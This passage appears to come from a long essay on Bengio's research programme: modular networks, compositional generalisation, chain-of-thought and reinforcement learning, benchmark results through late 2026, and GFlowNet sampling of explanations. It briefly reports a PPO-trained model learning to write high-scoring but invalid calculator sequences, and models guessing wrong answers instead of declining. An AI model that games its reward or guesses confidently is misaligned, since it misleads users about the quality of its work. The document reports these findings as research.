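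Bengio helped to test exactly that. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made artificial tasks in which they knew the right division of labour. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers and the name of a rule, and has to calculate

y = a × x₁ + b × x₂

where each rule has its own a and b. A network with as many modules as rules could give each rule its own module. They compared four designs of roughly equal size:

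- A monolithic network has no separate modules.
- A modular network decides from the numbers and the rule's name how much each module contributes.
- A third design decides from the rule's name alone, so the numbers can't distract it.
- An ideal modular network has the correct assignment built in.

Collapse means that some modules go unused while others do several jobs. One of the measures is 1 − R × (the share of work done by the least-used module), where R is the number of modules. It is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module does none. Specialisation means that different modules handle different rules. Mittal and colleagues measure it in several ways, including

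1 − I(module; rule) / log R

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing which module is active reveals about the rule. This is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 if the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule.

A network might have four modules for four equally common rules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles the other two, and the fourth is never used. Collapse is then 1, the worst possible value. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the specialisation score is 0.25, which is fairly good. A network that picks modules at random does well on collapse, with a score of 0, but badly on specialisation, with a score of 1.

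Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The ideal network won most comparisons, and its advantage was clearest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and the monolithic network was sometimes better when there were few rules. Trained modules specialised more than random ones would, but far less than the ideal ones. Both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have helped most. Hiding the numbers from the part that chooses modules helped only slightly.

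The shortfall arose because training did not find the better solution, just as it often failed to find the tree in SQOOP. Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough parameters, the modular network can represent everything the ideal one can, and every training step used new examples, so neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of data can explain the result.

The study was limited to simple rules, and the researchers did not tune the networks. The out-of-distribution tests used larger numbers or longer sequences, and the results closely tracked ordinary performance. Tests with withheld combinations of rules were left to future work. Even so, the study weakens the case for relying on modules alone. Mittal and colleagues conclude that networks need further inductive biases to specialise.

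### When recombination is guaranteed

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, works out what those biases would have to achieve. The main theorem, which Li checked with the proof software Lean, is that a model that gets every training example right will handle new combinations if and only if two conditions hold. First, the model's steps must be connected in the same way as the steps of the task. Second, each intermediate result must keep every distinction the task needs and no others.

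Li illustrates this with three bits, each 0 or 1. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The task is to take the XOR of the first two bits, and then the XOR of that result with the third. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110.

Suppose the network has the right two-step structure. For the input 100, the first step has to combine 1 and 0, as it did for 101, and the correct result is 1. The second step must then combine that 1 with the third bit, 0, as it did for 010, where the first two bits also differ. The network has therefore practised both steps, but never in the same input.

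The network can still fail if it stores one intermediate value for "0 then 1" and another for "1 then 0". The second step has never received the value for "1 then 0" together with a third bit of 0, so its answer for 100 could be anything. If the network has only two intermediate values and must use a different one for each of the two correct results, both orders must share a value. The answer for 100 must then match the answer for 010, which is 1.

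The example also shows why separating the underlying variables isn't enough. The network receives the three bits already separated, but if it merely memorised the six training cases, it would have no basis for answering the other two correctly. The methods in the last section for recovering latent variables, such as the heights of two balls, would not solve this part of the problem.

The "if" half of the theorem is more useful because it gives engineers goals: the right connections, varied enough data and pressure to compress. Li suggests minimising the entropy of each intermediate result, much as the information bottleneck method does. The "only if" half depends on a strong assumption, that a model can't provably generalise unless each of its parts has already received all its test inputs during training, or some equivalent condition holds. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to discover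 the structure of a task that nobody understands yet.

### What survives in large models

Of these ideas, attention has most clearly lasted. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced a form of it for machine translation in 2014, and transformers use it in every layer to select information from other parts of a text. The narrow workspace has not become a standard part of language models. Discrete codebooks are common, but mainly for turning images and sound into tokens that a model can process.

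Mixture-of-experts layers, which many large language models now contain, look most like Bengio's modules. In such a layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word), and only the highest-scoring few run. With 64 experts and two active, each token uses 1/32 of the experts' parameters. This design is mainly meant to make models larger without a matching increase in computation. But an expert keeps no state from one token to the next, and nothing requires it to correspond to a mechanism in the world.

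Engineers often add a penalty that makes the router spread work evenly across the experts, and Mittal and colleagues mention this load balancing as a possible remedy for collapse. But their random baseline also spreads work evenly, without any specialisation, so a balanced load doesn't show that the experts have divided a problem into reusable parts.

A large model might also learn to recombine from the variety of its training data, without modules of this kind. In a small example from SQOOP, the error rate of MAC, which had no hand-built layout, fell from 13.7% when each character was paired with one partner in training to 9.2% with two and 0.5% with 18.

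## Have larger models and step-by-step reasoning closed the gap?

If varied training data can teach a network to recombine what it knows, engineers may not need Bengio's special structures. But Goyal and Bengio call larger, more diverse datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases".

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had already argued nearly the opposite. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, general methods that can use much more of it, above all search and learning, overtake systems built on human knowledge within a few years. Researchers tend to build in that knowledge because they plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, and it is then one of the few ways to improve a system. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of moves, while most computer-chess researchers had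 been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton disagrees with Goyal and Bengio about how specific a network's built-in assumptions should be, but both sides recognise that deep learning already uses some. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", though he accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. Goyal and Bengio want to build in assumptions about objects and the causal relations between them. They count convolution and attention among deep learning's existing inductive biases, along with pre-training, which assumes that learning what inputs look like will help with later questions about them.

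Sutton's best examples, chess and Go, also don't settle whether more computing power helps with unfamiliar cases. The rules of these games never change, so more computing power lets a program practise more on the same task it will be tested on.

### What varied data can teach

The clearest evidence that practice can replace built-in structure comes from *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 small problems. Each problem had its own made-up language, with up to 14 worked examples and 10 questions. A word that meant "red" in one problem could mean "repeat three times" in another, so the network could lower its loss only by learning to work out meanings from each problem's examples instead of memorising them.

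To test the network, the researchers froze its parameters and gave it the nonsense language they had earlier taught to people. They had kept that language's grammar out of the training problems. The network from the best of ten training runs answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable response. When the researchers instead sampled responses in proportion to their probability, the network was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into the training answers.

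They then turned to SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates instructions such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, and the network is then tested on instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong. After practice on problems in which the researchers kept swapping the meanings of words, the same kind of transformer got 0.22% wrong.

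But the error rate was 100% on a version of SCAN that required longer outputs than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method can handle a question unlike any of the examples that come with it, but only if the problem as a whole resembles the practice problems.

The network had no special modules, so in that respect the result supports Sutton's view. But the researchers designed the stream of problems to teach recombination, so their knowledge of the task entered through the data. Goyal and Bengio had suggested that robust learners may need to train in settings where the distribution keeps changing, rather than on large fixed datasets.

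Two later experiments looked at which properties of ordinary training data matter. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, trained networks on two-part instructions such as "run twice and jump", using eight verbs. In training instructions joined by "and", one of the verbs never appeared in the first part. In the test it always did. The researchers varied the mix of verbs in the second part of the training instructions and measured its variety by entropy:

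H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + … + p₈ × log₂ p₈)

Here p₁ to p₈ are the shares of the eight verbs. If the restricted verb fills the second part every time, H is 0 bits, and little in the data leads the network to treat that verb like the others. If all eight are equally common, H is 3 bits.

Accuracy rose with entropy for all three standard types of network, from poor at 1 bit to good at 3 bits. Accuracy could also differ at the same entropy. A mix of four equally common verbs has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does a mix of all eight in which the restricted verb fills about 63% of the places. The transformer scored about 80% with the first mix and nearly 100% with the second. Raising the number of different training examples from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference when the entropy stayed the same, and larger networks did no better.

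A fourth network, built to treat all verbs as interchangeable, solved the task at every level, even at 0 bits. This fits Goyal and Bengio's description of inductive biases as training data in disguise. The built-in bias removed the need for variety, but whoever designed the network had to know in advance that the verbs were interchangeable.

Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, found a similar effect with pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres. They trained a network to fill in a missing word in a description of each picture, such as an object's shape, but left certain pairings of colour and shape out of the training set. With eight colours, the network identified shapes well on familiar pairings but got nearly all of them wrong on the pairings that had been left out, where guessing would have got 33%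 right. Apparently it had learned to infer shape from colour.

Training on more pictures of the same kind made performance on the missing pairings slightly worse. Increasing the number of colours to 216 raised accuracy on those pairings by as much as 89 percentage points. A network trained on a quarter of the 216-colour pictures still did much better than one trained on all 75,000 eight-colour pictures.

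One possible reason is that a network runs out of room to memorise so many pairings and has to learn shape separately. Del Río and colleagues tested this by varying the network's size, but smaller networks did worse and larger ones better. Accuracy depended more on how much an object's colour revealed about its shape in the training set. Randomly shifting the colours in each picture, a simple intervention that changes an object's colour but not its shape, also improved accuracy by up to 15 points.

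In both experiments, more varied data helped a great deal, while more data of the same kind helped little or not at all. SQOOP, the test with pairs of characters, showed the same pattern. Text from the web is far more varied than any of these datasets, which may be why large language models often recombine ideas well without a specially designed curriculum. They may still do badly with words or situations that appear on the web in only one or two contexts.

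### Reasoning one step at a time

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a question immediately, it must do all the work within that amount, much as a person responds out of habit. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps first. To add 58 and 67, it can write that 8 + 7 = 15, put down the 5, carry the 1, and add 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 to get 125. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

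Step-by-step reasoning has much in common with Bengio's account of System 2. It is slow, sequential and carried out in words. It also has a kind of narrow channel, since at each step the model writes a single token from a fixed vocabulary that is available to all later steps. But a model can look back over thousands of earlier tokens, whereas the global workspace holds only a few items at a time.

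In 2024, companies began releasing models trained specifically to reason this way. The training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at each problem, a checker marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, offer an explanation of why the second stage helps with new combinations. Worked solutions contain all the necessary steps but usually show them in the same contexts, so a model can learn whole solutions without learning which steps it can reuse elsewhere. Its own attempts are more varied. Suppose that a useful step appears in 10% of them, and that attempts succeed 60% of the time with the step and 20% without it. Of 1,000 attempts, 60 succeed with the step and 180 without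 it, so the step appears in 60 of the 240 successes, or 25%. In general, if p is the step's share of all attempts and Δ is the difference in success rates,

share among successes − p = p × (1 − p) × Δ / (overall success rate)

which here is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.24 = 0.15. Learning from the successes makes the step more common, and the next round can make it more common still. If p is zero, though, the model never tries the step and there is nothing to reward.

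Kong and colleagues tested their account on artificial tasks that combine several operations on strings of text. They trained models on combinations of three operations and tested them on new or longer combinations. Reinforcement learning on combined problems taught the individual operations just as effectively as direct practice, and the models could also use them in new combinations. When the researchers left one operation out of reinforcement learning, later practice on that operation alone didn't make up for the omission, but practice on combinations containing it did. The best results came when the worked solutions covered every operation and reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations that the solutions lacked.

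So a network can acquire something like Bengio's reusable modules without an engineer dividing it into parts. But the guarantee that Kong and colleagues prove requires training to include each local connection between steps, even if it never includes the whole combination. Li's theorem has a similar condition.

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that reasoning models had overcome barriers in abstraction, reasoning and programming. He and other researchers had believed such advances were "still many years into the future". He thought the largest remaining gap was in planning, especially over long tasks. He cited a study by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of the tasks the best systems could complete was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, they would reach human level on that family of tasks in about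 five years.

That is a considerable change from the view that networks first needed a new kind of inductive bias. Bengio was right that they needed something like deliberate thought, but it came mainly from applying the methods Sutton recommends to a general-purpose network with no built-in causal graph.

### Leading models in late 2026

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, are meant to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) states that players must explore, work out the goal and learn how the game behaves, and that the games avoid language and outside knowledge.

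When the third version came out on 25 March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026). The table shows some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
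| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The best models have thus closed the gap on all three tests. But the table also shows that success on one kind of unfamiliar problem can be a poor predictor of success on another. In July, GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the harder grid puzzles but scored under 8% on the games. Some smaller models still show the same split.

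The strongest version of GPT-6, called Astra, also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra's notes described each game as a set of logical rules, in a compact shorthand it made up as it played. This looks a lot like what Bengio hoped System 2 would do, which is to build a small, explicit model of how things work from little experience and then use it to plan.

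Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that carried forward only the notes Astra saved, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. With one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". Keeping its earlier reasoning seems to have improved Astra's score more than reasoning for longer at each turn.

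ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed goals and are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

Mathematics provides problems that are new to everyone. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. Most results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT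 Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Two months earlier, an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at about $2,000, based on what OpenAI charges customers for a related model. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

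These results go well beyond what Bengio or most other researchers expected in 2020. But they come from a field that suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a checker can often verify whether an attempt succeeded. A correct proof also stays correct, whereas a good driving rule can fail when roads or habits change.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

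Astra could master nearly every unfamiliar game in one test and still fall short on about four out of five freelance projects in another. Those projects may have failed for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as their length, a client's vague wishes or a model's trouble with some type of file, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between these causes. It does show that even the best model falls short of professionals on most of these projects, though the gap shrank quickly in a year.

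### What counts as new to a model trained on the web?

A high score shows generalisation only if the model hasn't already seen the answers. If test questions and their solutions appear on the web, a model can do well from memory. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out because companies seldom publish their training data. Wold and colleagues note that even with the data, measuring which parts and combinations occur in real text is generally intractable. This is why so many studies of recombination use artificial languages.

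It is also less clear what counts as an unseen case for a large language model. Bengio's North American driver has never driven in London, but a language model has been trained on many descriptions of driving on the left. A sum of two ten-digit numbers may appear nowhere on the web, but it is not a new kind of task. An open mathematical problem has no published solution, but the ideas needed to solve it may be scattered through the literature. A new ARC-AGI-3 game has rules that nobody has written down, though it may resemble other games.

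In Lake and Baroni's experiment, each question was new relative to the examples given with it, but the network had practised that type of problem thousands of times. Much of what large models do with unfamiliar questions could be generalisation of this sort. This is a real ability and is enough for many purposes, but it gives no assurance that models can handle types of problem that training never covered.

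To make sure that the problems in First Proof were new, eleven mathematicians took ten from their unpublished research and gave AI developers a week to solve them. The problems had never appeared on the internet, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's chief scientist said that an internal model had probably solved at least five, after the company withdrew its claim to a sixth. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. Such a test is small, however, and each problem can be used only once, because its solution then becomes public.

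Unsolved problems avoid that difficulty because there is no existing proof to leak. But a success can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* points out that it is often unclear how important such a problem is, or how hard mathematicians had tried to solve it. Epoch AI therefore relies on mathematicians to judge the significance of each problem in its collection. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counted significant contributions that AI systems had made on their own, including one on the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

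ARC Prize designs problems that need little outside knowledge and checks that ordinary people can solve them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people from the general public with no prior training. These checks matter because a model's failure on a new problem shows a gap only if people can solve that problem.

The test games in ARC-AGI-3 are not public, but others in the same format are. A company could train a model on those and on thousands of similar ones, which would make the secret games another case of new questions of a familiar type. We can't tell from the scores how much of the jump from 7.78% to 99.95% between July and September came from this kind of practice. Such practice would be a reason to expect less of Astra in situations that are nothing like a game, though its skill at the games would still be real, as a person's is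 after practice.

### When reasoning leaves its training distribution

Researchers can be certain that a test problem is new to a model only if they control all its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) therefore trains language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then tests them on new tasks, problems of a different length, and questions in a different format. The paper hypothesises that models learn to produce reasoning that resembles their training examples, so the quality of that reasoning should depend on how far a question departs from those examples. It concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

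This fits the SCAN results, in which Lake and Baroni's network failed completely on longer outputs. It also means that a well-written chain of steps is poor evidence that the answer is right, because a model can imitate the form of an argument on a question it can't solve.

It is less clear how far the conclusion applies to leading models. Training from scratch gives the researchers control, but it also removes the enormous variety of the web, and the experiments with verbs and colours suggest that variety often makes recombination possible. Kong and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained only to imitate solutions tend to fail when familiar steps come in an unfamiliar order, and that models which then go through reinforcement learning cope far more reliably. In their own experiments, which also used controlled artificial tasks, the models solved combinations that were missing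 from training.

These results don't refute the mirage hypothesis in its general form. Kong and colleagues' models recombined operations they had been trained on, and their theory doesn't guarantee success on a step that never occurs in training. The new proofs in mathematics show that such recombination can reach very far. So "mirage" seems too strong a word for what the best models do, even if their reasoning still depends on what they were trained on.

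A separate weakness is that models sometimes guess when they don't know the answer, instead of saying so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

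Suppose that two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives a wrong answer to 59% of those 40, it makes about 24 errors and declines to answer the other 16. If the second gives a wrong answer to only 4% of them, it makes one or two errors and declines to answer the rest. The models have the same accuracy, but the second is much safer to rely on because a user can look up the answers it doesn't give.

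A model's guessing rate seems to have little to do with how well it handles unfamiliar puzzles. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6.2 scored 100%, but their guessing rates on AA-Omniscience differ by a factor of about 15. However, AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of facts, so it doesn't measure how often these models recognise that they have misunderstood a new situation.

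## Does keeping several explanations in play make predictions safer in new situations?

An AI system that could tell when its explanation of a new situation might be wrong could ask for help instead of guessing. Ordinary training makes this difficult because it produces one network that fits the examples well and leaves out other explanations that fit about as well. Bengio proposes keeping many explanations, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data, and comparing their predictions.

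Suppose lorries of up to 20 tonnes have crossed a bridge safely for years. One theory is that the bridge can carry 60 tonnes, and another is that it starts to fail at 30. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior (its plausibility before the data) times its likelihood (the probability of the data if the theory is true). Both theories fit the past crossings equally well, so the posteriors are the same as the priors, say 0.9 and 0.1. Now a 40-tonne lorry arrives. The probability of a collapse is 0.001 under the first theory and 0.6 under the second.

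| Rule | Estimated risk of collapse |
|---|---|
| Use the most plausible theory alone | 0.001 |
| Average over both theories | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.061 |
| Use the most pessimistic plausible theory | 0.6 |

If the bridge's owner turns back every lorry with a risk above 1%, only the first rule lets this one cross. For a 15-tonne lorry the two theories agree, so all three rules give the same answer.

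Overconfidence does more damage when an AI system uses a model to choose its actions. A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to find plans that the model overrates. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues call these "false treasures", because the good results exist only in the model.

An average can also hide disagreement between theories. A single well-tested theory might give every 40-tonne lorry a 6.1% risk, which is the same figure we get by averaging two theories that sharply disagree. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes this objection to Bayesian averaging and recommends reporting a range or a set of probabilities, which here would run from 0.001 to 0.6. The disagreement also shows which experiments would help. Bengio (2022), in *GFlowNets and System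 2 Deep Learning*, proposes using the posterior to choose experiments that are likely to distinguish between the theories. For the bridge, that might mean measuring how far it bends under a known load.

### Sampling explanations in proportion to their plausibility

With more than a few theories, nobody can calculate the full average:

P(y given x and the data) = sum over theories of (posterior of the theory) × P(y given x, theory)

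There are 29,281 possible causal graphs for five variables and more than 4 billion billion for ten. Instead of considering every theory, one can use a sample in which each theory appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The traditional sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts with one theory and makes many small random changes, mostly towards more plausible theories. Bengio objects that MCMC can take exponentially long to move from one group of good theories to another if all the theories in between are implausible.

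A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds each theory from scratch, one piece at a time. It learns to produce finished objects with probabilities proportional to a reward, so if the reward is prior times likelihood, it samples from the posterior. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, give a condition that every path from the start to a finished object x must satisfy:

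Z × (product of the forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of the backward probabilities)

R(x) is the reward and Z is the total reward of all possible objects. The forward probabilities are the network's chances of taking each step. The backward probabilities describe taking the object apart, and they matter because several paths can lead to the same object.

Suppose a driver is in traffic that has stopped completely. The possible explanations are roadworks (reward 6), ice (reward 1) and both together (reward 3), so the rewards sum to Z = 10. The network picks one cause, then either stops or adds the other. It can reach "both" by adding the causes in either order, and each order gets a backward probability of ½.

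| Path | Forward probabilities | Z × forward | Reward × backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks, stop | 0.75 × 0.8 | 6 | 6 × 1 |
| Ice, stop | 0.25 × 0.4 | 1 | 1 × 1 |
| Roadworks, then ice | 0.75 × 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 × ½ |
| Ice, then roadworks | 0.25 × 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 × ½ |

The network therefore outputs "roadworks" 60% of the time, "ice" 10% and "both" 30%. Without the backward probabilities, each order would receive the full reward of 3, and the network would output "both" 46% of the time.

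In training, the loss for a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side. If the network chose roadworks first only half the time, the left side for the third path would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 instead of 1.5, and the loss would be about 0.16. The network also has to learn Z, because adding up all the rewards is infeasible in a realistic problem. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every path, the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward.

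Standard reinforcement learning maximises the reward instead. Here it would always answer "roadworks", and a driver who acted on that would ignore a 40% chance of ice. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) show the difference in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They asked GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for random whole numbers between 0 and 100, and it produced some far more often than others. Reward-maximising training gave every valid number the same reward, so the model could get the full reward without correcting this imbalance. GFlowNet training made the model produce all the numbers almost equally often.

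Reinforcement learning and GFlowNets are closer than this contrast suggests, because the training goal matters more than the algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can reach the same solution as a GFlowNet if it also rewards randomness and assigns suitable rewards to the intermediate steps.

In practice the loss never reaches zero on every path, and the network can't try them all. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the remaining loss to the error in the sampled distribution and proves guarantees about how training converges. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates a failure in which a GFlowNet keeps sampling a region it has already learned well and misrepresents other regions of high probability. This could be serious for predictions in new situations, because the neglected region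 might contain the theory that predicts danger. The reward itself can also be uncertain, and *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) develops a way to estimate how uncertain this makes the network's choices.

### Which causal graphs fit the data?

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Deleu, Góis and colleagues, including Bengio, used a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs. The GFlowNet starts each graph with no arrows and adds one at a time until it selects a stop action. The software blocks any arrow that would create a loop. The reward for a graph is its prior probability times its likelihood.

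With five variables, the researchers could compute the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 graphs. On 20 artificial problems with 100 observations each, the GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows closely followed the exact ones. With 20 variables, the GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and other methods, and with 50 it was still competitive but less consistent.

They then tested the methods on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, comparing the results with a published graph of 17 links that may be incomplete. They scored each method by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. From 853 observations without interventions, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none did much better than guessing. With 5,400 observations, including some from six interventions, the GFlowNet scored 0.700 and MCMC 0.665.

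An earlier study calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow for this second dataset, and those probabilities scored 0.816, so the GFlowNet achieved less than two-thirds of the exact method's advantage over guessing. In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio hopes that such approximation errors will shrink towards zero as the method scales up.

More data can make the problem harder, though. Deleu and colleagues found that as the dataset grows, the posterior concentrates on a few graphs. Adding one arrow can then raise or lower the reward enormously, which makes the network hard to train. Scoring each theory also takes longer with more data. In one test in *Particle GFlowNets* (2026), scoring time grew with the square of the number of observations and used up most of the time saved by a faster sampler.

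The sampled graphs can still be a useful starting point. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) started with graphs from Deleu and colleagues' method, refined them with its own method, and recovered the protein links more accurately than when it started without those graphs. But these studies measured how well the graphs matched a reference, which does not show that averaging over graphs gives better warnings in an unfamiliar situation.

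### Sampling chains of reasoning

In a language model, the hidden explanation can be a chain of reasoning that leads from a question to its answer. Hu and colleagues, who also include Bengio, trained GPT-J to sample such chains in proportion to

P(chain given question) × P(answer given question and chain)

A chain scores well if it is a plausible thing to write after the question and makes the correct answer likely. For a new question, the model samples several chains and combines their answers. (The Scientist AI Predictor can work in a similar way, by averaging over sampled statements, as Bengio and colleagues describe.)

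In the first test, the model had to decide whether a sentence about a film expressed an opinion or stated facts. It sampled ten reasons and chose the answer by majority vote. The table gives accuracy by the number of labelled examples used in training.

| Training | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
| GFlowNet | 71.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
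| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 78.7% | 89.9% |

Sampling reasons helped a good deal with 10 or 20 examples but gave no advantage with 50. This fits Goyal and Bengio's expectation that a good inductive bias matters most when data is scarce.

The second test was arithmetic with a calculator that could add or subtract only two numbers at a time. The model trained on sums with three or four numbers, and the researchers also tested it on sums with five.

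| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO, a reward-maximising method | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

On the longer sums, the GFlowNet was about three times as accurate as supervised fine-tuning. But it was almost four times as accurate on sums with four numbers, which were in the training data. So it seems to have learned the task better in general, without being especially good at extending it to longer sums. PPO did badly because its reward came from GPT-J, which didn't reliably score good reasoning above bad. The model trained with PPO learned to write sequences that scored highly but weren't valid instructions to the calculator.

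Hu and colleagues note that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't correct that knowledge, so it doesn't address hallucination or poor calibration. They suggest using the spread of sampled chains to measure a model's uncertainty, but did not test this.

Others have since applied trajectory balance to larger models. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They report average improvements on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO, a widely used reward-maximising method, and 5.1% over PPO. Their models also produced more varied solutions. However, in *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that FlowRL's extra network for estimating Z contributed nothing. When they replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy went from 35.61% to 36.19%. The network also seems to have made training unstable, with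 enormous updates at 55 of 421 steps.

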